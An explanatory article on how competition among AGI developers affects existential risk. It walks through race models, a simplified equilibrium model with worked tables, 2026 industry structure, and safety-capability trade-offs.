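# Competition among AI developers and the risk of AGI: does a fragmented industry raise it, and when does consolidation lower it?

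## What do fragmentation and conditional doom risk mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of their leaders warn that it could cause a catastrophe, up to the death of everyone. Economists who model the race to AGI call that outcome "doom".

A developer is any firm or public project trying to build AGI, and "lab" and "firm" mean the same thing here. Competition among developers affects this risk partly through speed, because more companies usually bring more money and chips, so the field moves faster. It is less obvious how the risk changes if the money and chips stay the same and only the number of owners changes.

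Suppose the world has 3 million chips fit for training advanced AI. One developer could own them all, three could own a million each, or ten could own 300,000 each, and the total computing power would be the same. But if a lone developer would use half its chips to reach AGI sooner and the rest for safety, while each of ten rivals would use 80 percent to reach AGI sooner, the split alone would move 900,000 chips from safety to speed.

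Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) posed the question in this form in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and concluded that splitting the pool pushes effort toward speed. Their study is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, released before journal review. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, credits the result about a fixed pool to that study, but notes that Armstrong and colleagues had already shown in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful.

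This result conflicts with the usual presumption in competition policy that rivals are good for the public because they push a firm to cut its prices, improve its product and release it sooner. With AGI, an earlier release may be dangerous, and a catastrophe would also harm people who never bought anything. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes", Dziuda said in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. Her claim is about races with an enormous reward for coming first, and she doesn't dispute that competition often benefits consumers and spurs innovation.

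### The basic terms

The resource pool is all the compute, talent and money in the industry, where compute means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Chinese chip supply in 2026 is a clear example. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Huawei expected to have capacity for about 750,000 AI chips that year for all Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told his investors that he needed 200,000 to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. By his estimate, 750,000 chips would supply three developers, with some left over. Ten developers with equal shares would get 75,000 each, too few for any of them to train the model he described.

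Fragmentation means dividing the same pool among more developers. Consolidation means reducing the number of independent developers through merger, acquisition, exit or a joint project.

The speed share is the fraction of a developer's resources that it spends on arriving sooner, with the rest going to safety. This definition leaves out the compute used to serve customers, which is a lot at real companies. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. If we exclude the compute used for customers, the speed share is 50 out of 55, or about 91 percent. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate of what any company does.

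Nobody knows when a developer will reach AGI, so modellers use an arrival rate, the chance per year that the developer reaches it if it hasn't already. If the rate is λ, the chance of arrival within T years is 1 − e^(−λT). A rate of 10 percent a year means an average wait of ten years and a 63 percent chance of arrival within ten.

If the developers succeed independently of one another, their rates add up. Three developers at 4 percent a year each give the industry a rate of 12 percent, which cuts the average wait from 25 years to a little over eight, and each developer wins a third of the time. If one of them doubles its rate to 8 percent, the industry's rate rises to 16 percent and that developer wins half the time. The same formula converts a constant hazard into a probability. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year.

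The last basic term is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per developer, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two developers each pick a speed share of 50 or 80 percent. If both pick 50, each expects a payoff of 10. If both pick 80, each expects only 6, because the danger has grown. If one picks 80 and the other picks 50, the faster one expects 12 and the slower one 3. Each developer does better by picking 80 whatever its rival does (12 rather than 10 if the rival picks 50, and 6 rather than 3 if the rival picks 80). So both pick 80 and expect 6, although both would prefer the outcome in which each expects 10. When economists claim that fragmentation raises the speed share, they mean the share in equilibrium, after every developer has adjusted to all the others.

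### Conditional and total doom risk

Conditional doom risk is the probability of existential catastrophe given that AGI has arrived. Total doom risk is the probability that AGI arrives by a stated date and causes catastrophe. If the conditional risk is the same whenever AGI comes, total risk is the conditional risk multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives by that date.

The two are easy to confuse, and a policy can push them in opposite directions. The table uses invented numbers to compare an industry left alone with two policies. One policy gives every developer more resources, so AGI comes sooner but each developer can do more safety work. The other is a government cap on every developer's resources, so AGI comes later but developers do too little safety work.

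| | Arrival rate per year | Conditional doom risk | Total doom risk within 10 years | Total doom risk within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 10% | 20% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| More resources for each developer | 20% | 16% | 13.8% | 16.0% |
| Cap on each developer's resources | 5% | 25% | 9.8% | 19.4% |

Over ten years the cap looks best and the extra resources look worst. Over thirty years the ranking is reversed, because by then AGI has probably arrived under every policy and the overall risk depends mostly on the conditional risk. Extra resources overtake "no policy" after about 14 years, and the cap loses its advantage over "no policy" after about 28. Two people could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about the policies if one cares about the next decade and the other about the century.

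The table probably understates the benefit of delay, since it assumes that a system arriving in 2050 is as dangerous as the same system arriving in 2030. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up and reduces the hazard from later, stronger systems. One year of safety research at the scenario's baseline cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. That figure also comes from an illustrative calibration, but if it is even roughly right, waiting lowers the conditional risk as well.

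The distinction matters less for fragmentation itself than for policies on resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fragmentation raises both the industry's total speed and the conditional risk, so it raises the total risk by any given date. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer but can raise or lower the conditional risk.

Published percentages should be read with the same care. Gan's main scenario uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan also reports a lower case of 25 percent. Both figures cover only the danger during the "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. They don't account for the chance that this period starts late or never. This makes them close to conditional doom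 risk, and it would be a mistake to quote them as the chance of doom by 2035, for example.

### Three changes that all pass for "more competition"

In the opening example, a fixed pool of 3 million chips is split, passing from one owner to three or ten. Pure cases of this are rare, but a court would create one if it broke a developer in two.

Adding a developer with new resources is different. If three developers own a million chips each and a fourth arrives with another million, both the number of developers and the pool of chips grow. If AGI then comes sooner, the extra chips might be the whole reason. The Harris School of Public Policy describes the 2026 result in terms of firms that "enter the market", which sounds like this case. In the paper's abstract, however, the effect of fragmentation comes from a shift within a fixed pool, and resources per firm are a separate matter.

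Actual entrants tend to combine new resources with ones already in the field. In December 2026 AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean had raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up scientific progress with AI. He founded it with other former senior Google employees, so much of the founding talent came from the existing pool. The money was new only if the investors wouldn't otherwise have backed another AI developer.

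The division of the prize can also change while the same developers own the same chips. Suppose three developers compete for profits worth 90. Coming first instead of second is worth 90 if the winner takes everything, but only 30 if the winner gets 50 and the others get 20 each, so developers have much less reason to hurry. Gan considers an extreme version in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears even though there are as many labs as before.

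In a model, the effect of fragmentation can depend on whether new labs add hazard of their own. Gan finds that more labs make each lab race harder if the number of labs doesn't affect the industry's hazard at a given level of research. If each new lab instead adds a fixed hazard, each lab's research share can fall as the number of labs grows, though the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

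The fixed pool is a thought experiment that isolates the effect of the number of developers, and it describes the industry's recent history poorly. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A listing like that can bring money into the race without adding a developer.

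### The industry at the end of 2026

The number of frontier developers depends on how strictly one defines the term. The strictest count includes three, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Gan's scenario also uses three. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three companies within ten days in November: Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th.

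A looser count gives seven developers. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models), the Chinese firms Moonshot and Z.ai, and then Google. Including Alibaba and DeepSeek brings the total to nine.

The leading developers' models are very close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, which in mid-2026 put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The best models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Developers' resources are much less equal than their scores. Transformer reported that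 OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" with around eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. A model that assumes developers are identical is therefore a tolerable approximation for the top three but a poor one for the wider field.

The lead changes hands often. GPT-4 held the top of Epoch's index for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, each held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days. Counting models overstates the turnover among companies, because a company can overtake its own model, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in December 2024. Epoch also treats any increase as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs since GPT-4.

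Rankings were still changing in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon to top the Artificial Analysis index in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, about ten weeks after Google had ranked seventh there. The model that leads on benchmarks isn't always the most useful in practice. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in early December, but complained that it had become less useful in many ways and still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5.

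Mergers and acquisitions have barely changed the number of AI developers. AI Central's *Staying the Course* (2026) counts seven acquisitions by OpenAI and one by Anthropic in the first four months of 2026, but the acquired companies made tools and applications. They included a personal-finance startup and a company that tests AI software. Meta's November purchase of Conductor, a coding app, was of the same type (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*).

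The clearest example of a merger between two model developers is that of Cohere, of Canada, and Aleph Alpha, of Germany. Inc. Russia reported in September that they had signed a definitive agreement, which regulators still had to approve. Neither company is at the frontier, and Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing on foundation models and turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI. A merger between any two of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would be different in kind, but none has taken place.

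## Why would splitting a fixed pool of resources shift effort toward speed?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that each firm must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for the safety work that lowers the doom risk. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account, the firms believe that coming first has enormous value and know that an unsafe AGI could end in catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm every firm, including any that had stayed out of the race, no matter which one caused it.

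The economists conclude from these assumptions that splitting the pool raises total speed and conditional doom risk, because each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed.

If ten firms each had a tenth of the chips and divided their effort between speed and safety as a single owner would, AGI would take just as long on average and carry the same risk. Any shift toward speed must therefore come from incentives that make a firm with nine rivals want a different balance from a firm with none.

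The result stated here comes from the working paper's abstract, which contains no equations. The model below is much simpler and is meant only to show how such a result can arise. Its formulas and numbers are not from the paper.

### A simplified model

Suppose N identical firms split a resource pool R evenly, so each holds R/N. A firm with speed share s reaches AGI at the rate (R/N)s per period. If R is 1 and five firms each have a speed share of 25 percent, each firm's rate is 5 percent per period and the industry's is 25 percent.

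The race ends when the first developer reaches AGI, and the chance of doom equals the share of its resources that the winner put into speed. A winner that put 25 percent into speed causes a catastrophe one time in four. This rule is crude, but it keeps the algebra short.

If the winner avoids catastrophe, it receives a prize V and the other firms receive nothing. If it doesn't, every firm loses D. Firms prefer to get the prize sooner, so they discount the future at rate ρ per period.

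The answer depends on only two ratios. The first is d = D/V, a firm's loss from doom divided by the value of the prize. When d is 1, doom would be as bad for a firm as winning would be good. The second is k = ρ/R, the firms' impatience divided by the fastest rate at which the pool could produce AGI.

### From one firm's choice to the equilibrium

Call the firm we are following firm i. Its speed share is s_i, its arrival rate is a_i = (R/N)s_i, and the industry's rate A is the sum of all the firms' rates. While the race is on, firm i wins safely at the rate a_i(1 − s_i), and each such win is worth V. Some firm causes doom at the rate Σ a_j s_j, where the sum runs over all the firms, and that costs firm i an amount D. The race is still on at time t with probability e^(−At), and discounting shrinks a payoff at that time by e^(−ρt). Adding up over all future times divides everything by ρ + A,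 so the firm's expected payoff is

U_i = [a_i(1 − s_i)V − D Σ a_j s_j] / (ρ + A)

Dividing the top and bottom by R/N, and measuring the payoff in units of V, gives

u_i = [s_i(1 − s_i) − d Σ s_j²] / (Nk + Σ s_j)

The firm picks the s_i that makes this as large as possible, taking the other firms' shares as given. At the best choice, a tiny change in s_i makes no difference to the payoff, which is what economists call the first-order condition. For a fraction, it holds when the derivative of the top times the bottom equals the top times the derivative of the bottom. Here the top changes by 1 − 2s_i − 2ds_i and the bottom changes by 1, so

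[1 − 2(1 + d)s_i](Nk + Σ s_j) = s_i(1 − s_i) − d Σ s_j²

The numerator is a downward-curving parabola in s_i and the denominator is a straight line, so the payoff has a single peak, where this condition holds.

Since the firms are identical, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s. The sum of the shares is then Ns and the sum of their squares is Ns². Dividing both sides by N leaves

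[1 − 2(1 + d)s](k + s) = s(1 − s)/N − ds²

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives the equation for the equilibrium speed share:

s²(2 + d − 1/N) − s[1 − 1/N − 2(1 + d)k] − k = 0

The left side is negative when s is 0 and positive when s is 1, and the equation has exactly one solution in between. The number of firms enters only through 1/N, which is multiplied by s(1 − s). Adding firms lowers 1/N, so the left side falls below zero at the old speed share, and s has to rise to bring it back to zero. So in this model fragmentation raises the speed share, whatever the cost of doom and however impatient the firms are.

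### The size of the effect

When d = 1, k = 0.1 and R = 1, the equation for three firms becomes (8/3)s² − (4/15)s − 1/10 = 0, whose positive solution is s = 1/4. The table gives the results for other numbers of firms.

| Number of firms | Speed share, and conditional doom risk | Average wait for AGI (periods) | Chance that AGI arrives within 5 periods | Total doom risk within 5 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
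| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 | 51.6% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 | 71.3% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 3.7 | 74.5% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 3.4 | 76.7% | 22.3% |

The total doom risk nearly triples when the number of firms rises from one to five. Part of the increase comes from AGI arriving sooner, but most comes from the winner being less careful. If five firms brought AGI forward as much as they do in the table but kept the lone firm's conditional risk of 14.5 percent, the total would be 10.8 percent instead of 20.4 percent.

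The first few splits also cause most of the shift toward speed. Going from one firm to two adds more than seven percentage points to the speed share, while going from five to ten adds fewer than two. As the number of firms grows without limit, the share levels off at about 31 percent. Within the model, splitting the pool always shifts effort toward speed, but the size of the shift depends on the values chosen for d and k, which nobody has measured for the AI industry.

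### Why a firm with more rivals hurries more

A lone firm wins whenever AGI arrives, so speed brings its prize forward but doesn't make it more likely to win. A firm with rivals has an extra reason to hurry, because speed also raises its chance of beating them. This is the contest effect, and it grows with the number of firms. If one of two equal firms raises its arrival rate by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percent in relative terms, because it already had half the chances and could only gain from the other half. One of ten equal firms gains about 0.9 percent from the same increase.

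A firm's own corner-cutting, however, adds to the danger only if that firm wins. When one of ten firms trims its safety budget, another firm arrives first nine times out of ten, and the cut makes no difference. In a larger field, each firm wins less often, so speeding up brings both less benefit and less added danger. But the benefit shrinks less, because rivals hold more of the total chance of winning, and the firm can take some of it by speeding up.

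Suppose the prize is worth 100 and five firms agree to use the lone firm's speed share of 14.5 percent. Each then expects a payoff of about 1.5. If one of them secretly raises its share to 24.2 percent, its chance of winning the race rises from 20 to 29.5 percent and its expected payoff roughly doubles to 3.1. Each of the other four expects to lose 1.4. All five have the same incentive, so they keep raising their shares until each reaches 27.3 percent.

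The first-order condition also shows this when rearranged as s = (1 − u)/(2(1 + d)), where u is what the firm expects from the race in equilibrium, as a fraction of the prize. A firm that reaches AGI ends the race and so gives up whatever it could have expected from continuing. The lone firm expects 42 percent of the prize, so it has reason to be careful. Each of five firms expects a loss equal to about 9 percent of the prize, so it has nothing to gain from letting the race continue. That expected loss puts the example above what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size.

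Impatience explains why a lone firm puts effort into speed, but only a small part of why competing firms do. If firms hardly discounted the future, a lone firm's speed share would fall toward zero, since it could wait as long as it liked for a safe AGI. With two firms, each would still choose a speed share of about 20 percent, and with five, almost 29 percent.

When a firm chooses its speed, it also ignores the loss of D that each rival would suffer if the firm won and caused doom. This is the hazard externality. If the five firms in the example could bind themselves to a single speed share, they would be best off at 6.3 percent, less than a quarter of what they choose separately.

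That figure is lower than the lone firm's 14.5 percent because five firms together lose five times D in the event of doom, while a lone firm loses only D. Giving each firm the full D makes sense if D stands for the lives of its owners and staff, since splitting a company in two doesn't halve the loss to each person, but it makes less sense if D stands for the firm's existing business, because each half has less to lose than the whole did. Dividing D equally among five firms raises their equilibrium speed share from 27.3 to about 40 percent, so the simple model may well understate the effect of fragmentation.

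### Does safety work have to slow a developer down?

All of this assumes that speed and safety compete for the same resources. Other race models make the same assumption. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, actors divide their resources between a technology's performance and its safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, assumes that the standards needed for safety are costly and slow a developer down. Their agreement isn't evidence for the trade-off, since each model assumes it.

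The assumption about chips is plausible, because a chip that is testing a model for dangerous behaviour can't train the next model at the same time. But developers also use chips to serve customers. Gan holds safety at 5 percent of compute, so a lab that speeds up takes chips away from serving customers. Speed is still dangerous in that model, because a faster lab reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. Speed can therefore cause harm without taking resources from safety, but the fragmentation result is about resources shifting from safety to speed.

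A related trade-off is the "alignment tax" or "safety tax", which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training. According to the review in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), machine learning researchers have studied the tax since 2021, and later work found that safety training can disturb the reasoning of models built to reason at length.

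The tax seems to depend heavily on the training method. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of it to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This adjusts the whole answer, although only some parts determine whether it is safe. The paper's method concentrates the changes on those parts and loses less reasoning ability for the safety it gains. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence is a reason to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

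These findings weaken the version of the trade-off in which a safer model must be a worse one. They are less relevant to the version in the race models, in which a developer gives up other work to do safety work. A training method might not make the finished model any worse but still have taken fifty researchers a year to invent, when they could have been working on capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to capabilities. If that is right, competition mostly discourages techniques that are hard to add or that do more damage to capabilities.

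A stronger objection is that safety work often improves capability too. An AI system that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. We can add this to the simplified model by letting each unit of safety work also count as a fifth of a unit of speed. The lone firm then puts no resources into speed alone, because its safety work already brings AGI closer. Fragmentation still raises the speed share, to 5 percent with two firms, 11.3 percent with five and 13.4 percent with ten. But with five firms, the total doom risk within five periods falls from 20.4 percent to 8.7 percent. If a third or more of safety work counts as speed, no firm in the example puts resources into speed alone, however many rivals it has, and the fragmentation effect disappears.

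That version is too optimistic about the effect of reaching AGI sooner. With a spillover of a fifth, five firms reach AGI after 3.4 periods on average, compared with 3.7 before. In the model, this does no harm because doom depends only on the winner's split. But if safety also takes calendar time, as Gan assumes, safety work that speeds up AGI leaves less time for safety.

Developers can also label work as safety when it mainly makes their models more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how companies can present capability gains as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise with general capability. If a developer reports spending 30 percent of its resources on safety, but half of that only improves capability, it actually spends 85 percent on speed, not 70. According to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), safety and capability research are not simply at odds, but researchers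 who claim to improve safety should show that the improvement leaves general capabilities roughly unchanged. Without such a check, outsiders can't distinguish a helpful spillover between safety and capability research from capability spending relabelled as safety.

Making safety research more productive doesn't remove the pressure to hurry either. In Gan's illustrative scenario, raising the productivity of safety research by a quarter would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same pace. But the labs respond by raising capability research's share of compute from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. People often respond to safety improvements against other kinds of risk in the same way, giving up part of the added safety to go faster.

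### Whose safety decides the outcome?

In the simplified model, the danger depends only on how the winner divides its effort between speed and safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* makes the same assumption. This might exaggerate the effect of fragmentation, because a firm can reason that its own carelessness won't matter if another firm wins.

The effect is larger if the chance of doom depends on the average speed share across the industry rather than on the winner's alone, perhaps because developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. A firm's carelessness then adds to the danger even when it loses, but adds much less when it wins, because the other firms' habits dilute it. Each firm therefore has less reason to be careful, and five firms choose a speed share of 37.4 percent, compared with 27.3 percent when only the winner's share counts.

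Perhaps more importantly, the model makes danger depend on the share of its resources that the winner spends on safety, not on how much safety work it has done. In the example, the lone firm puts 0.855 units of resources into safety, while each of five firms puts in only 0.145, about a sixth as much. If making AGI safe takes the same amount of work regardless of a company's size, a winner from a fragmented industry would be far less prepared. Most of that gap would exist even if no firm had changed its priorities, because dividing the same safety work among five firms leaves each with only a fifth of it.

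The harm from splitting the pool depends on how much safety research the firms share and how much of it is duplicated. If all five publish their research and none of it overlaps, the winner can draw on 0.727 units, not far below the lone firm's total. If they keep it secret, or all repeat the same experiments, the winner has little more than its own 0.145. Fragmentation is therefore less worrying if safety research is mostly public and easy to reuse than if it consists of detailed work on each company's own models.

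### Does the first arrival decide everything?

The model also assumes that the first firm to arrive wins the whole prize, and the result depends heavily on this. If the winner gets half of the prize and the other four firms divide the rest equally, the speed share of five firms drops from 27.3 to 16.7 percent, only slightly above the lone firm's 14.5. If all five get equal parts, every firm gains and loses exactly as much as the others, so each chooses the speed that is best for all five. The speed share then drops to 6.3 percent, and fragmentation no longer makes the race faster.

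Gan's model is sensitive in the same way. In it, arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Halving the effect of a head start on those odds cuts the share of compute each lab spends on research from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also traces the race to the bottom to first-mover advantages, and finds that competing firms can instead hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

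The size of the prize matters as well as how it's divided. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing means trading some safety for a competitive advantage, but argues that people may overestimate what the winner gains. If the prize in the simplified model is worth only a third as much relative to the loss from doom, five firms choose 14.4 percent and a lone firm chooses 8.7 percent, a smaller gap than with the original prize.

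The lead on benchmarks changes often, and developers who lost it have stayed in business and often won it back. This suggests that reaching AGI first would not be decisive. But AGI might be different, for example if the first developer to have it can use it to improve its own systems too quickly for others to catch up. And developers who think coming second is worth nothing will race even if the profits later turn out to be widely shared.

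The danger might also continue after one developer builds a safe AGI, because the others could keep going. The simplified model leaves this out by assuming that a safe winner ends the race for good. If all five developers eventually reached AGI, each with the same independent 27.3 percent chance of causing doom, the chance that at least one would cause it would be about 80 percent. That is surely too high, because the later developers would have learned from the winner and a safe AGI might help protect against later ones. But the calculation illustrates a danger that grows with the number of developers even if none of them changes its speed share.

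*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, while progress on safety gradually raises the level of capability they can reach without danger. When the risk is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, they race forever in every equilibrium. Higher risk, more patience or faster progress on safety makes it easier for them to hold back. Firms can therefore face pressure to race even when no single moment decides the winner. Because the model has only two firms, it doesn't show whether adding more would increase that pressure.

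## Why would firms race toward something they expect to lose by, and do more resources help?

Each of the five firms in the simplified model expects to lose from the race, yet none quits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern in their own model when the market exceeds a critical size. All firms then race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for each of them. In markets below that size, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI.

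In the Harris School of Public Policy's account, Dziuda argued that a firm would still race because its rivals are racing and a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

### Where the cutoff lies

In the simplified model, each of N equal firms has a 1/N chance of winning, and the chance of doom equals the speed share s. With V for the prize and D for the loss from doom, a firm's expected payoff at the moment AGI arrives is

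V(1 − s)/N − Ds

Adding firms lowers this payoff because each firm is less likely to win and the higher speed share makes doom more likely. When doom is as bad for a firm as the prize is good (d = D/V = 1), two firms have a speed share of 22.1 percent, and each expects 0.390V − 0.221V, or about +0.17V. Five firms have a speed share of 27.3 percent, and each expects 0.145V − 0.273V, or about −0.13V. This is the same loss as the 9 percent of the prize in the previous section, which was discounted for the wait.

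To find the cutoff, recall that a firm's speed share is (1 − u)/(2(1 + d)), where u is what it expects from the race. At break-even u is zero, so s = 1/(2(1 + d)). Setting the payoff above to zero gives N = (1 − s)/(ds), and substituting for s gives

N = 2 + 1/d

If doom is as bad as winning is good (d = 1), the cutoff is three firms. If doom is twice as bad, the cutoff falls to 2.5, and three firms would race despite expecting to lose by it. An industry of seven developers, one of the looser counts for 2026, would be above the cutoff even if they considered doom only a quarter as bad as winning is good. The formula doesn't include the size of the resource pool or the firms' impatience, so in this model neither affects whether an industry is above the cutoff.

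Whether firms race at a loss depends on what they can win and lose. If the winner gets half the prize and four losers divide the rest, the five firms break even, so sharing the prize raises the cutoff from three firms to five. If the firms divide a total loss equal to V among themselves, instead of each suffering it in full, they never reach the cutoff, although they race faster.

The second case matters because a company may lose only its business in a catastrophe. Gan and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* both assume this. In their models a disaster ends a firm's future profits, so its expected payoff can fall toward zero but never below it. The firms still race too fast. But for racing to have negative expected value, the people in charge must count losses beyond the company's own, such as their lives.

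### Why quitting is worse

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one of the five firms stops trying to reach AGI, while the other four keep their speed share of 27.3 percent. The average wait for AGI rises from 3.7 to 4.6 periods, because a fifth of the chips no longer contribute to speed. The firm that quit benefits from this delay, but it can no longer win the prize and still suffers in full if one of the others causes doom. It expects to lose 18.8, instead of 9.4 had it stayed in. Even if the other four respond by lowering their speed share to 26.3 percent, it still expects to lose 17.9.

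In this model, quitting is a poor choice however many firms compete, because it gives up a chance at the prize that a firm could keep at almost no risk. A firm that puts only a tiny share of its resources into speed still has a small chance of winning, and if it wins, it will almost certainly be safe.

This leaves out any good the firm could do with its resources after quitting the race. Only the winner's own safety work counts in the model, so research by a firm that has quit is wasted. If the firm gave that research away and the others used it, quitting could be the better choice, but only if the research halved the other firms' chance of causing doom, from 27.3 percent to below 13.7. The model also leaves out what firms spend to stay in the race. Staying in is worth 9.4 to each firm when there are five and only 4.7 when there are ten, so a firm that must spend more than that should leave.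 Such costs would limit how far above the cutoff an industry could go.

All five firms would rather nobody raced, since each would then lose nothing instead of 9.4. But if the other four stopped, the fifth could race at a speed share of about 21 percent and expect to gain 17. Every firm has this incentive, so a promise to stop would need enforcement.

The temptation depends on being able to build AGI fairly safely by going slowly. If AGI were more than 50 percent likely to end in doom however carefully anyone built it, no firm in the example would want to build it alone. But a firm whose rivals were about to finish anyway would still do better to compete. Racing and stopping could then both be stable, and a firm's choice would depend on what it expected the others to do.

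### Do more resources make the race safer?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on conditional doom risk changes sign at the critical market size. The table shows both effects in the simplified model when every firm's resources double.

| Number of firms | Conditional doom risk, before and after | Average wait in periods, before and after | Total doom risk within 5 periods, before and after |
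|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% → 11.6% | 6.9 → 4.3 | 7.5% → 7.9% |
| 2 | 22.1% → 21.4% | 4.5 → 2.3 | 14.8% → 18.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% → 25.0% | 4.0 → 2.0 | 17.8% → 22.9% |
| 5 | 27.3% → 27.8% | 3.7 → 1.8 | 20.4% → 26.1% |
| 10 | 29.1% → 29.9% | 3.4 → 1.7 | 22.3% → 28.4% |

Resources affect the speed share by changing what a firm gives up when it ends the race. When two firms race, each expects to gain. More chips bring that gain sooner, which raises its value today from 11.6 to 14.6 (if the prize is 100) and gives each firm more reason to be careful. With five firms, each expects a loss, and more chips bring it sooner, so it weighs more today (11.4 instead of 9.4). Each firm then has even less reason to let the race continue, so it hurries to win before another does. With three firms, each expects neither a gain nor a loss, so more chips don't change what it gives up by ending the race.

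Conditional risk changes by less than one percentage point in every row but the first. Timing changes much more. With two firms, doubling the resources makes the winner slightly more careful but raises the total risk of doom within five periods from 14.8 to 18.8 percent. The extra resources reduce total risk only over horizons longer than about 15 periods.

For the same reason, a compute limit in a concentrated industry can lower total risk for many periods even though it raises conditional risk. If a government halves the resources of two firms, conditional risk rises from 22.1 to 22.9 percent, but the average wait for AGI nearly doubles, to 8.7 periods, and total risk stays lower than without the limit for about 29 periods. With five firms, halving resources delays AGI and slightly lowers conditional risk. In this model, then, the number of firms determines whether a compute limit involves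 a trade-off, but someone worried about the next few periods would want the limit in either case.

Dziuda's more practical reason for supporting a small number of firms is that resources give them room to work on both safety and capability. The simplified model leaves this out because it measures safety by the share of resources spent on it, not the amount of work done. Each of the five firms does about twice as much safety work after its resources double, which could lower the conditional risk even above the cutoff. But if more powerful systems need more safety work, the extra work might not be enough.

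The model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) centres on whether more resources make AI development safer. Developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance, and higher performance improves their chance of winning. Safety improves with the compute spent on it at a rate α, performance improves with its own compute at a rate β, and higher performance makes safety harder to achieve at a rate θ. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ).

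If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by 16 percent. So Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes identical developers safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if it is smaller. They studied only two developers here, so we can't tell from this result whether the answer changes with more of them. But it does show that something other than the number of firms can also reverse the effect of resources. They also note that researchers know far less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does, so existing research doesn't settle which case applies.

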